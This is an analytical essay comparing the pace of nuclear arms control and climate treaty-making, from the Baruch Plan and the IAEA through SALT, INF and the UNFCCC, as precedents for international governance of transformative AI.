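# Nuclear Weapons and Climate Governance as Precedents for Governing Transformative AI: How Fast Rules Were Made, and What Made Them Possible

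## The two precedents and four ways to measure their pace

No government can remove the dangers of nuclear weapons or climate change by acting alone. Since 1945 states have built up treaties, an inspection agency and a habit of negotiation around nuclear weapons. Since about 1990 they have done something similar, with weaker rules, for greenhouse gases. Nobody designed either arrangement in advance, and the parts that lasted were added piece by piece. The United States did propose a comprehensive plan for nuclear energy in 1946, under which the United Nations would control nuclear resources. The Financial Times' *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* holds up that proposal as a model of ambition, but Washington and Moscow never agreed on the terms. Later attempts to stop the growth of strategic arms through comprehensive multilateral schemes also failed, according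 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*.

People who want rules for advanced AI now look to both cases. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* opens with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, proposes combining the flexible pledges of the 2015 climate agreement with the testing and verification of nuclear control. The RAND researcher Michael Vermeer is more guarded. His *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology and three other cases and finds none of them a perfect analogue.

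If nuclear weapons and climate change came under partial control without a plan for the end state, how long did that take, and can we learn anything about AI from the answer? The length of time depends heavily on what counts as control and when the counting starts.

### The physical problems and three terms

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons that split further nuclei. With enough fissile material packed closely together, the reaction multiplies in millionths of a second, and any harm from the explosion comes within hours. In practice, the fissile material is either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, so a bomb-maker needs either an enrichment plant to concentrate it, or a reactor to make plutonium and a chemical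 works to extract it. These facilities are costly and hard to hide, so a government that wants to stop the spread of bombs can watch for them.

Greenhouse gases warm the planet slowly. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat that would otherwise escape to space, and part of it stays in the air for centuries. Its concentration has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 420. Warming depends on the accumulated stock, so a country that halves its emissions is still adding to the problem, and warming stops only when the world's net carbon dioxide emissions fall to about zero. A tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted, and almost everyone emits some.

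Transformative AI means AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A regime is the set of treaties, institutions, norms and habits by which states manage one problem. A binding limit is a cap or ban that international law obliges a state to keep. Pledges and duties to report are not binding limits, and much of the disagreement about which precedent moved faster comes from treating all three as the same thing.

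### Four intervals

All four intervals begin at the point of alarm, when a danger became a concern for governments and the public as well as specialists. For nuclear weapons, the obvious choice is August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. For climate, it is 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun and governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science. For AI, it is November 2023, when 28 countries, including China and the United States, met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models.

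From there, one can count the years to:

1. an institution: a permanent international body for the problem, which outlives the talks that produced it;
2. a first limit: any binding limit on the dangerous activity;
3. a limit on the giants: a binding limit that covers the largest holders or emitters, which means the United States and the Soviet Union for weapons, and the United States and China for gases;
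4. a decline: a lasting, measured fall in the amount of the dangerous thing.

The figures in the table are differences between calendar years, so any of them can be off by nearly a year. Where a treaty has two dates, the table gives the time to agreement first and the time to entry into force second.

| Step | Agreed | In force | Years from alarm | Interval it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons (alarm: August 1945)** | | | | |
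| IAEA Statute | 23 Oct 1956 | 29 July 1957 | 11 / 12 | Institution |
| Partial test ban | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 18 / 18 | First limit |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 23 / 25 | None |
| SALT I accords | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | 27 / 27 | Limit on the giants |
| INF Treaty | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 42 / 43 | Decline |
| **Climate (alarm: 1988)** | | | | |
| IPCC | Nov 1988 | n/a | 0 | Institution |
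| UN Framework Convention | 9 May 1992 | 21 Mar 1994 | 4 / 6 | None |
| Kyoto Protocol | 11 Dec 1997 | 16 Feb 2005 | 9 / 17 | First limit |
| Paris Agreement | 12 Dec 2015 | 4 Nov 2016 | 27 / 28 | None |
| Limit on total emissions of the giants | Not reached | n/a | 38 so far | n/a |
| Decline in world emissions | Not reached | n/a | 38 so far | n/a |
| **AI (alarm: November 2023)** | | | | |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 17 May 2024 | Not by Sept 2026 | 1 / 3 so far at last report | None |
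| UN scientific panel on AI | Aug 2025 | n/a | 2 | Institution |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Sept 2026 | n/a | 3 | None |
| Any binding limit between states | Not reached | n/a | 3 so far | n/a |

Several of these entries rest on a judgement, including the choice of the IAEA as the nuclear institution. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, on 24 January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission less than six months after Hiroshima, but the commission deadlocked and the Assembly dissolved it in 1952. Counting it would cut the nuclear figure from twelve years to less than one. The IAEA is the better choice because it lasted. President Eisenhower proposed it to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, and 81 nations approved its founding text unanimously, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016). The agency's page on the IAEA's *Statute*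 dates that approval to 23 October 1956, while the official treaty record, the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957), carries the date 26 October. Both give 29 July 1957 as the date the statute entered into force.

The partial test ban, which forbade its parties to test nuclear weapons in the air, in space or under water, was signed one day short of eighteen years after the bombing of Hiroshima. Negotiators had been working on a ban for more than eight of those years, and the US National Archives' *Milestone Documents* attributes the delay to the technical problems of verification and the swings in East–West relations. The treaty took effect on 10 October 1963, according to the UK government's *UK Depositary Status List*. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 had already banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, but nobody was testing bombs there, so it did not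 stop any existing tests.

No interval measured here ends with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it is the agreement most people would name first. Its firm prohibition on having nuclear weapons applies to states that had none, and it set no numerical limit on the American or Soviet arsenal. States signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, and it came into force on 5 March 1970 (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). It now has 191 parties (Nuclear Energy Agency, *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty or NPT)*).

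The first such numbers came in the two accords of SALT I, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. According to the US Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, one accord restricted missile defences to two areas in each country. The other, the *Interim Agreement* (1972), capped offensive missile forces. It was signed on 26 May and entered into force on 3 October. A history by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a five-year holding action that essentially froze missile numbers where they stood. The freeze covered only launchers. The United States could by then put several separately aimed warheads on one missile, and the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* explains that the talks did not limit these, so warhead numbers kept growing. A limit on the superpowers can therefore come long before a decline, in this case fifteen years before.

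The decline is easier to date. According to NTI's *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles Between USA and USSR*, the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles was the first to reduce nuclear arms instead of setting a ceiling. It required the destruction of 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, with on-site inspectors to check (*Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). The world's warhead total peaked around 1986, so counting warheads instead would give nearly the same date.

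Historians who divide the period by qualitative judgment rather than measured time place the turning point close to the SALT date. In *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, Miller, Legvold and Freedman label the years from 1945 to 1970 "Unmanaged Competition" and the next thirty "Managed Rivalry". Their unmanaged period includes the founding of the IAEA, the test ban and the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

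### How the ranking changes with the measure

Climate had a treaty much sooner than nuclear weapons did. Governments agreed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change four years after the alarm. At the same point in the nuclear case, in 1949, the commission negotiating controls was deadlocked and a second state had become a nuclear power. But the climate treaty was a framework convention, which sets a goal and a standing process and leaves specific limits to later agreements, so it did not require any state to cut emissions by a stated amount.

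Which precedent reached its first limit faster depends on whether one counts to agreement, entry into force or the date the limit applied. States agreed the Kyoto Protocol, which capped industrialised countries' emissions, nine years after the alarm, half the eighteen years that the test ban took. They then needed more than seven years to collect enough ratifications, so the protocol entered into force seventeen years after the alarm, only one year faster than the test ban. The caps applied only from 2008, twenty years after the alarm, so by that measure the nuclear case was faster, because the test ban took effect 66 days after signature.

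Limits on the main rivals came sooner for nuclear weapons than for climate. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted caps on their own missiles after 27 years. After 38 years, no treaty legally caps the total emissions of the United States or China. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, China had no cap under it, and the Paris Agreement lets each state choose its own target. One exception is a 2016 amendment to the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which obliges states to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a family of coolant gases that also warm the climate. Both countries had ratified it by 2022. If this partial limit counts for climate, then the test ban, which was also partial and bound both rivals, should count for nuclear weapons. Nuclear limits still came first on that measure, after 18 years compared with 34 for climate.

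All of this measures how fast states reached agreements, not how long the agreements lasted. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, 2024) describes several recent collapses, including Russia's suspension of New START, the last treaty to cap the two largest arsenals. New START expired in February 2026. The INF Treaty ended after 31 years in force when the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, the date given by the U.S. Department of Defense. The nuclear record is clearly better than the climate record on only one measure, limiting the largest powers, and that limit has lapsed for now.

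It is too early to rank the two precedents by how soon a decline began. World emissions have not begun a lasting fall in the 38 years since 1988, and the total number of nuclear weapons had not begun to fall by 1983, 38 years after Hiroshima.

### Where AI stands after three years

AI has an institution of a kind, the international scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Like the IPCC, it assesses evidence and has no power to inspect anybody. AI also has a treaty text, a framework convention that the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, adopted in May 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported that the talks included the United States and ten other non-members, and that the drafting took two years. The convention was adopted six months after Bletchley, but work on it had begun before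 the alarm over AI.

By September 2026 the convention was still not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and only the European Union had deposited one, according to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The article cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because a government that signs gains a reputation for supporting rules on AI and can put off the detailed domestic changes. Signing does create a weak legal obligation, since signatories must not defeat a treaty's purpose before they ratify it. The European Union's own AI law contains real bans, but it governs only one market and creates no obligations between the United States and China.

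The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to share their practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

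That is probably not a binding limit yet. It rests on one official's account of a conversation, not a treaty, and it covers the military use of AI but not the development of more capable systems. The Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The incident channel is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963 than the test ban that followed in August, though even the hotline came almost eighteen years into the nuclear age.

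So AI governance is not behind the two precedents. Three years after their alarms, nuclear weapons (in 1948) and climate change (in 1991) had no binding limits or finished treaties. Whether there is as much time to govern AI is a separate question.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS* cites an estimate of a 70% chance that an agreement on AI oversight could be in legal force within six months of being reached. The test ban, SALT I and the INF Treaty all took effect that quickly, but each needed ratification by only two or three governments. The IAEA Statute took nine months, the Non-Proliferation Treaty twenty months, and Kyoto seven years. The estimate therefore looks reasonable for a deal between the United States and China, but much too optimistic for a convention with many parties.

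### The choice of starting year

Hiroshima is a natural place to start the nuclear count, but there was an earlier warning in August 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt describing the possibility of a uranium bomb. A comparable climate warning came in 1979, when the first World Climate Conference met and a US National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C. The climate count could also start in 1992, when governments first formally accepted that there was a problem to solve.

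The first nuclear limit came 18 years after 1945, or 24 years after 1939. For climate, Kyoto entered into force 26 years after 1979, 17 years after 1988 and 13 years after 1992. Which precedent looks faster therefore depends on the starting dates. Climate diplomacy appears five years quicker if the counts start in 1945 for nuclear weapons and 1992 for climate, but eight years slower if the climate count starts in 1979.

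Pairing 1939 with 1979 makes sense because experts gave warnings in both years. But the nuclear programme was secret until 1945, so no government could have opened negotiations about it, whereas only lack of interest prevented a climate treaty in 1980. The years from 1979 to 1988 are therefore a fair measure of slow diplomacy, unlike the years from 1939 to 1945, and this counts somewhat against climate governance.

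The nuclear rivals were faster to accept a limit than the largest emitters, whichever dates are used. The rivals' limit came 27 or 33 years after the nuclear alarm, while the largest emitters still have no limit on their total emissions after 34, 38 or 47 years. In the closest of the six pairings, the difference is only a year. Even when partial limits are counted, no choice of dates gives a limit on either group in less than eighteen years.

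The AI count has the same difficulty. In January 2015, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called for research on safe and beneficial AI. Counting from that expert warning gives eleven years without a binding limit, instead of the three since Bletchley. There is also an argument for starting later than Bletchley, which was a conference, because the nuclear count starts with the destruction of two cities. If rival governments will accept limits on themselves only after something on the scale of Hiroshima, the AI count has not started.

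## How nuclear limits were built from partial agreements

Governments first tried to settle the whole nuclear problem at once. The American plan of 1946 failed within months, and the agreements that later took hold were much narrower. Negotiators reached each one by leaving out a dispute they could not resolve.

### The plan for a single nuclear owner

In January 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants how international control might work. The chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The five finished their study in less than eight weeks. It became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state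 whose committee supervised the work.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that a ban on nuclear weapons enforced by inspections could not work. Making fuel for power stations involves most of the same steps as making bombs, so inspectors would have to watch everything and still guess at a country's intentions. The report cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to understand the technology as well as the operators did, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would take a job that was largely auditing. Rivalry between countries was a more serious problem. As long as governments could lawfully make fissile material, each would suspect the others of preparing to cheat, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

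The consultants proposed that a new Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made fissile material. States would keep only the harmless activities, under licence. Any enrichment plant in national hands would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to establish its purpose. The consultants believed that nobody could release atomic energy on a large scale without uranium, which made the scheme conceivable by limiting what had to be controlled to a definite list. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no single country would end up with all of them.

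The plan's order of events was awkward, since the United States would share scientific information early, hand over plants later and give up its bombs last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might cut one year from the five a capable rival would need to build a bomb. It also stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs on the day the authority opened.

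### What Baruch changed, and the Soviet answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch kept the authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. His main addition was penalties for violators that no great power could block with its Security Council veto. He demanded them in *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He reasoned that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

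According to *Time*, delegates who applauded the speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic." Acheson thought the clause was also pointless, because the only serious sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and other states could go to war whatever the voting rules were. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the attempts at nuclear control between 1944 and 1951, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) suggest that Baruch had oversold the clause to the American public and could no longer retreat from it.

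Five days after the speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. States would ban the bomb first and destroy existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would punish violators under their own domestic laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have had to destroy them in exchange for other states' promises not to build any.

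The Soviet position shifted a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for lacking international control. Stalin agreed to add permanent inspection bodies, but they would sit within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. He had also begun a crash programme to build a bomb fifteen months earlier.

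The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The proposals still needed the Security Council's approval. According to the US Department of Energy's history, published by OSTI, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, and that fewer would have been enough. The plan began with a survey of uranium supplies, which would have exposed Soviet deposits while the United States still had its bombs and could still withdraw. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared this to asking Moscow to show its only two cards before Washington decided whether to go on playing. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed targets to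 bomb. And neither side wanted a deal very much. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and Stalin does not seem to have been especially afraid of an arms race.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more skilful diplomacy could have saved the plan. They think success would have required something like a different Soviet leader, or two superpowers with equal forces that could have made equivalent concessions. They also warn that this is one case, which historians know mostly from the American side. Still, later history supports their point about equal forces, because the two countries did not cap their missiles until they had roughly equal forces.

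*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that AI governance researchers tend to read the episode as a warning. The blogger Signore Galilei, in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), warns that a single powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The next forty-five years of arms control mostly support this view.

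### An agency without the power to punish

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech, Eisenhower proposed the IAEA and asked for far less than Baruch had. Governments with nuclear programmes would donate some uranium and fissile material to the agency for peaceful use. They could start at once, "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence" (speech text from the Nuclear Museum), without first renouncing the bomb.

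Even this was too ambitious. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, written for the IAEA's thirtieth anniversary, Eisenhower had four tasks in mind. The main one was to reduce American and Soviet stocks of fissile material until neither side had enough for a knock-out blow. When the agency opened in 1957, none of the four looked achievable soon.

The founders gave the agency two jobs, promoting nuclear energy and checking that its help did not serve military ends. The statute, as quoted in International Information Programs' *International Atomic Energy Agency Fact Sheet*, qualifies the second job with the words "so far as it is able". The founders set aside disarmament and settled the argument about the veto in Moscow's favour. If the agency's board finds a violation, it reports to the Security Council, where the great powers can still block any penalty. The agency itself has no authority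 to punish offenders, as the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) stresses in its review of Röhrlich's history of it. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have stayed out of an agency that had that authority.

The agency's value came from its work on safeguards, which looked minor at the time. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection that check whether nuclear material has gone to weapons. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) traces the first public proposal for them to a joint American, British and Canadian declaration of November 1945, but nobody had tried them internationally on any scale. In 1959 the agency arranged for Canada to supply three tonnes of uranium to a Japanese research reactor, and its staff had to work out how to keep track of the uranium. They had general rules for small reactors by 1961 and for large ones by 1964. The Soviet Union had at first sided with India and other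 developing countries against strict safeguards, but it dropped its opposition in 1963. When governments later needed an inspector for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the agency already had rules and several years of practice.

### Stopping tests, first by promise and then by treaty

Nuclear tests were easier to single out for limits than the weapons themselves. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect, and by the mid-1950s the fallout had alarmed people around the world.

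In August 1958 the United States and Britain offered to stop nuclear testing for a year once treaty talks began. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped too. The three governments had halted testing without signing an agreement, leaving the dispute over verification for later, and each monitored the others with its own instruments.

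This moratorium lasted almost three years, although France, which took no part in it, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would, and within two months had set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. The moratorium was a promise with no notice period or procedure for complaints, and each side could prepare new tests while observing it. But during the pause, the Geneva negotiators had drafted treaty articles and identified the points on which they could not agree.

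Talks on a full nuclear test ban stalled over underground tests. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leadership regarded such inspections as spying. By early 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union had offered three, and neither would move further.

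The Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and finished it in ten days. They could work that fast partly because the two Western governments had proposed a draft of the same limited ban the previous August, and partly because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into wanting an agreement.

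Under the treaty, the rivals limited their own weapons programmes by law for the first time, without needing inspectors on anyone's soil. More than a hundred states signed within months, and those without the bomb accepted a restriction on any weapons programme they might later start. With testing partly settled, the disarmament conference in Geneva could turn to which countries should be allowed to have the bomb.

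### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, article by article

The treaty of 1968 is short, and most of it makes sense only as a trade. Its first ten articles contain the substance.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| I | States with nuclear weapons may not transfer them, or control over them, to anyone, and may not help other states to make them. |
| II | All other parties may not receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons. |
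| III | Parties without the weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. |
| IV | Every party keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others should do so. |
| V | States with the weapons will share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for instance in digging canals. |
| VI | Every party must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race soon and on nuclear disarmament. |
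| VII | Groups of states may set up regional zones free of nuclear weapons. |
| VIII | The parties may amend the treaty and hold a conference to review it every five years. |
| IX | A "nuclear-weapon state" is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. |
| X | A party may leave on three months' notice, and after 25 years a conference decides how long the treaty will continue. |

Under Articles II, III, IV and VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let inspectors check. In return they got access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the five countries with nuclear weapons would negotiate about giving them up. Article V also promised them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, but this turned out to be worthless because the technology never became practical.

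Before the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they had to settle whether West Germany could share control of nuclear weapons. The United States had been planning a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several allied countries, but the Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that gave West Germans such a share. The United States dropped the plan. Articles I and II do not mention the American bombs already stationed in Europe under American control, which let each side read the text in its own way. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts with Article III blank because they had not agreed on who would inspect Western Europe, and they filled it in five months later.

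The larger dispute was about disarmament. India, Sweden and others wanted the nuclear powers to commit to specific steps, such as a complete test ban or a halt to producing fissile material, but Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no specific steps or deadline.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty led fairly directly to two developments. The IAEA, which had been checking individual reactors and shipments, became responsible for checking all the peaceful nuclear material in a country. On the day the treaty was signed, President Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks on their own missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia seven weeks later delayed the talks until November 1969.

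### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

Early in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what counted as a strategic weapon. The Soviet Union wanted to include American aircraft based in Europe, since they could reach Soviet territory, and the United States refused. In May 1971 the two sides agreed to stop seeking a complete settlement and to deal only with missile defences and launchers. They left bombers, the aircraft in Europe and multiple warheads for later.

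Limits on defences came first because both sides had seen how defences could drive the arms race. If one country can shoot down some of the missiles aimed at it, the other has a reason to build more. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the SALT accord on defences, allowed 100 interceptors at each permitted site, and a 1974 protocol cut the sites from two per country to one. The launcher freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States with 1,054, an imbalance the Americans could accept because they had more bombers and more warheads per missile.

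The ABM Treaty barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to count its missiles, and it set up a Standing Consultative Commission where officials could raise suspected violations in private. Both provisions proved useful for decades. A congressional study of the Baruch Plan, available through govinfo, appeared soon after the treaty was signed, and its foreword suggested that the promise of a second round of talks might matter more than the limits. In that second round, the Soviet delegation handed over official figures for its own strategic weapons for the first time. The US Senate never approved the resulting treaty, SALT II, but both countries broadly kept to it until 1986.

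### INF and START I

Negotiations on intermediate-range missiles in Europe began in 1981 and collapsed in 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out after American missiles arrived there. Talks resumed in 1985, but the Soviet Union now treated intermediate missiles, strategic missiles and space-based defences as one package. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on very large cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks failed over Reagan's plans for missile defence.

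In February 1987 Gorbachev offered to negotiate intermediate-range missiles separately from the rest of the package. He also stopped asking for British and French missiles to count toward the limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty that December, again reaching a narrow agreement soon after failing to reach a sweeping one.

The treaty's inspection system carried over to the next one. The United States created an On-Site Inspection Agency to carry out the treaty and stationed inspectors beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals region. When the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) came into force, the same agency carried out the inspections, and the Americans at Votkinsk stayed on under the new rules.

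START I, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. The negotiators had again kept the hardest matters out of the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union gave up its demand for a joint settlement on missile defence, but announced that it might leave START if the United States left the ABM Treaty. Separate political declarations covered cruise missiles on ships, and a bomber carrying many bombs counted as a single warhead.

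Five months after START was signed, the Soviet Union ceased to exist, leaving its strategic weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already defined a legal status that the last three could take, so diplomats did not have to invent one. In 1992 the three countries agreed to join the treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and Russia would not let START take effect until they had done so. Ukraine joined on 5 December 1994, and START entered into force the same day.

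### How one agreement helps the next

A narrow agreement leaves behind people who know the subject, data that both sides accept, and routines for dealing with each other. Gerard Smith worked on the founding of the IAEA for the State Department in the 1950s and later led the American delegation to SALT I. Paul Nitze served on that delegation and then opened the INF talks in 1981. Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet plan in 1946, signed the test ban as foreign minister in 1963. In 1961, while the test-ban talks were still going on, the United States set up a permanent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, so it no longer had to assemble a new team for each negotiation.

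Reusing parts of earlier agreements could save a lot of time. START I took nine years to negotiate. Its successor, New START, took about eleven months in 2009 and 2010, when negotiators could borrow definitions, counting rules and inspection procedures that both militaries already used.

Political relations probably determined when a nuclear treaty became possible, and earlier agreements probably determined how much governments could do before the opportunity passed, which was often soon. Between 1979 and 1985, the United States and the Soviet Union had experienced negotiators, agreed data and a working commission, but they concluded no new arms treaty. After Gorbachev took power, they concluded the INF Treaty in under three years. Accumulated experience cannot make leaders want an agreement. But better relations cannot explain why inspectors were already at Votkinsk, or why three new countries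 had a treaty ready to join.

### Did partial steps do more harm than good?

Arsenals kept growing long after SALT I, and both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after the partial ban than before it. Some of these weapons and tests were concessions to the US military. Kennedy secured its support for the test ban by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff backed SALT I on condition that the United States went ahead with a new submarine and a new bomber.

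A defender of partial agreements can reply that the alternative was no limits at all. Washington and Moscow kept working on nuclear weapons throughout the talks on the Baruch Plan, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that nuclear stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, before any treaty restrained either side. The campaign group ControlAI makes this argument in *Cold War to Code War*, conceding that SALT did not really reduce arsenals but crediting it with preparing the way for treaties that did.

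This reply works well for the ABM Treaty, which stopped a race in defences that both countries had started, but less well for multiple warheads. The United States had justified them largely as a way to get past Soviet defences, yet it kept deploying them after the treaty had limited those defences to almost nothing. Henry Kissinger, who had run the American side of SALT, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what multiple warheads would lead to.

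Partial steps can also reduce the pressure for larger ones. After the 1963 partial ban moved tests underground, the fallout largely disappeared, and so did most of the public anger. A treaty banning all tests took another 33 years and has still not entered into force. A few more years of fallout might have produced a complete ban, but in 1963 nobody had a solution to the dispute over inspections. Accepting the partial ban was probably right, though its supporters tend to leave out that it weakened the push for a complete one.

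Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty complain that it made an unequal order permanent. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons because they tested them before a cutoff date, and forbids them to everyone else who joins. India called this discrimination, refused to sign and tested a device in 1974. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out. When the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, the countries without weapons gave up their best means of pressing the others to carry out Article VI. Out of frustration, many of them negotiated a separate treaty in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons outright, but no country that has the weapons has joined it.

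The best defence of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is that countries without the bomb gain mainly from one another's restraint. A government that gives up nuclear weapons is much safer if its neighbours do the same and inspectors confirm it, whatever the five recognised nuclear powers do. In 1963 Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, though the treaty is only one of several possible reasons. The gain from mutual restraint is a good reason to join an unequal treaty, but it does not excuse the five for doing so little under Article VI in the first two decades.

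The Baruch Plan was also unequal, since the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage. That inequality helped defeat the plan, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived despite being more unequal. The 1946 plan disadvantaged the Soviet Union, which could refuse and build its own bomb. By 1968 the terms favoured both superpowers, and they could press other countries to sign.

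## How climate rules moved from fixed targets to reviewed pledges

Dozens of large economies emitted greenhouse gases, and every member of the United Nations had a seat at the climate talks. No two countries could draft a climate treaty between themselves and press the others to sign it, as the two superpowers could with nuclear weapons. Governments first tried fixed legal targets, in the Kyoto Protocol, and then self-chosen pledges, in the Paris Agreement. Both treaties build on the framework convention of 1992.

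### A goal, a duty to report and an annual meeting

Formal talks on the convention began after 21 December 1990, when the UN General Assembly set up a negotiating committee open to all member states, according to the legal note *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. The committee had to finish before a summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, and it adopted a text on 9 May, less than seventeen months after its creation. Governments could move that fast because they agreed to very few burdensome obligations.

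The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (United Nations, 1992) aims to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". It gives no figure for that level, and requires only that ecosystems have time to adapt, that food production is not threatened and that economies can keep developing. Governments first formally adopted a temperature limit, 2°C, in 2010.

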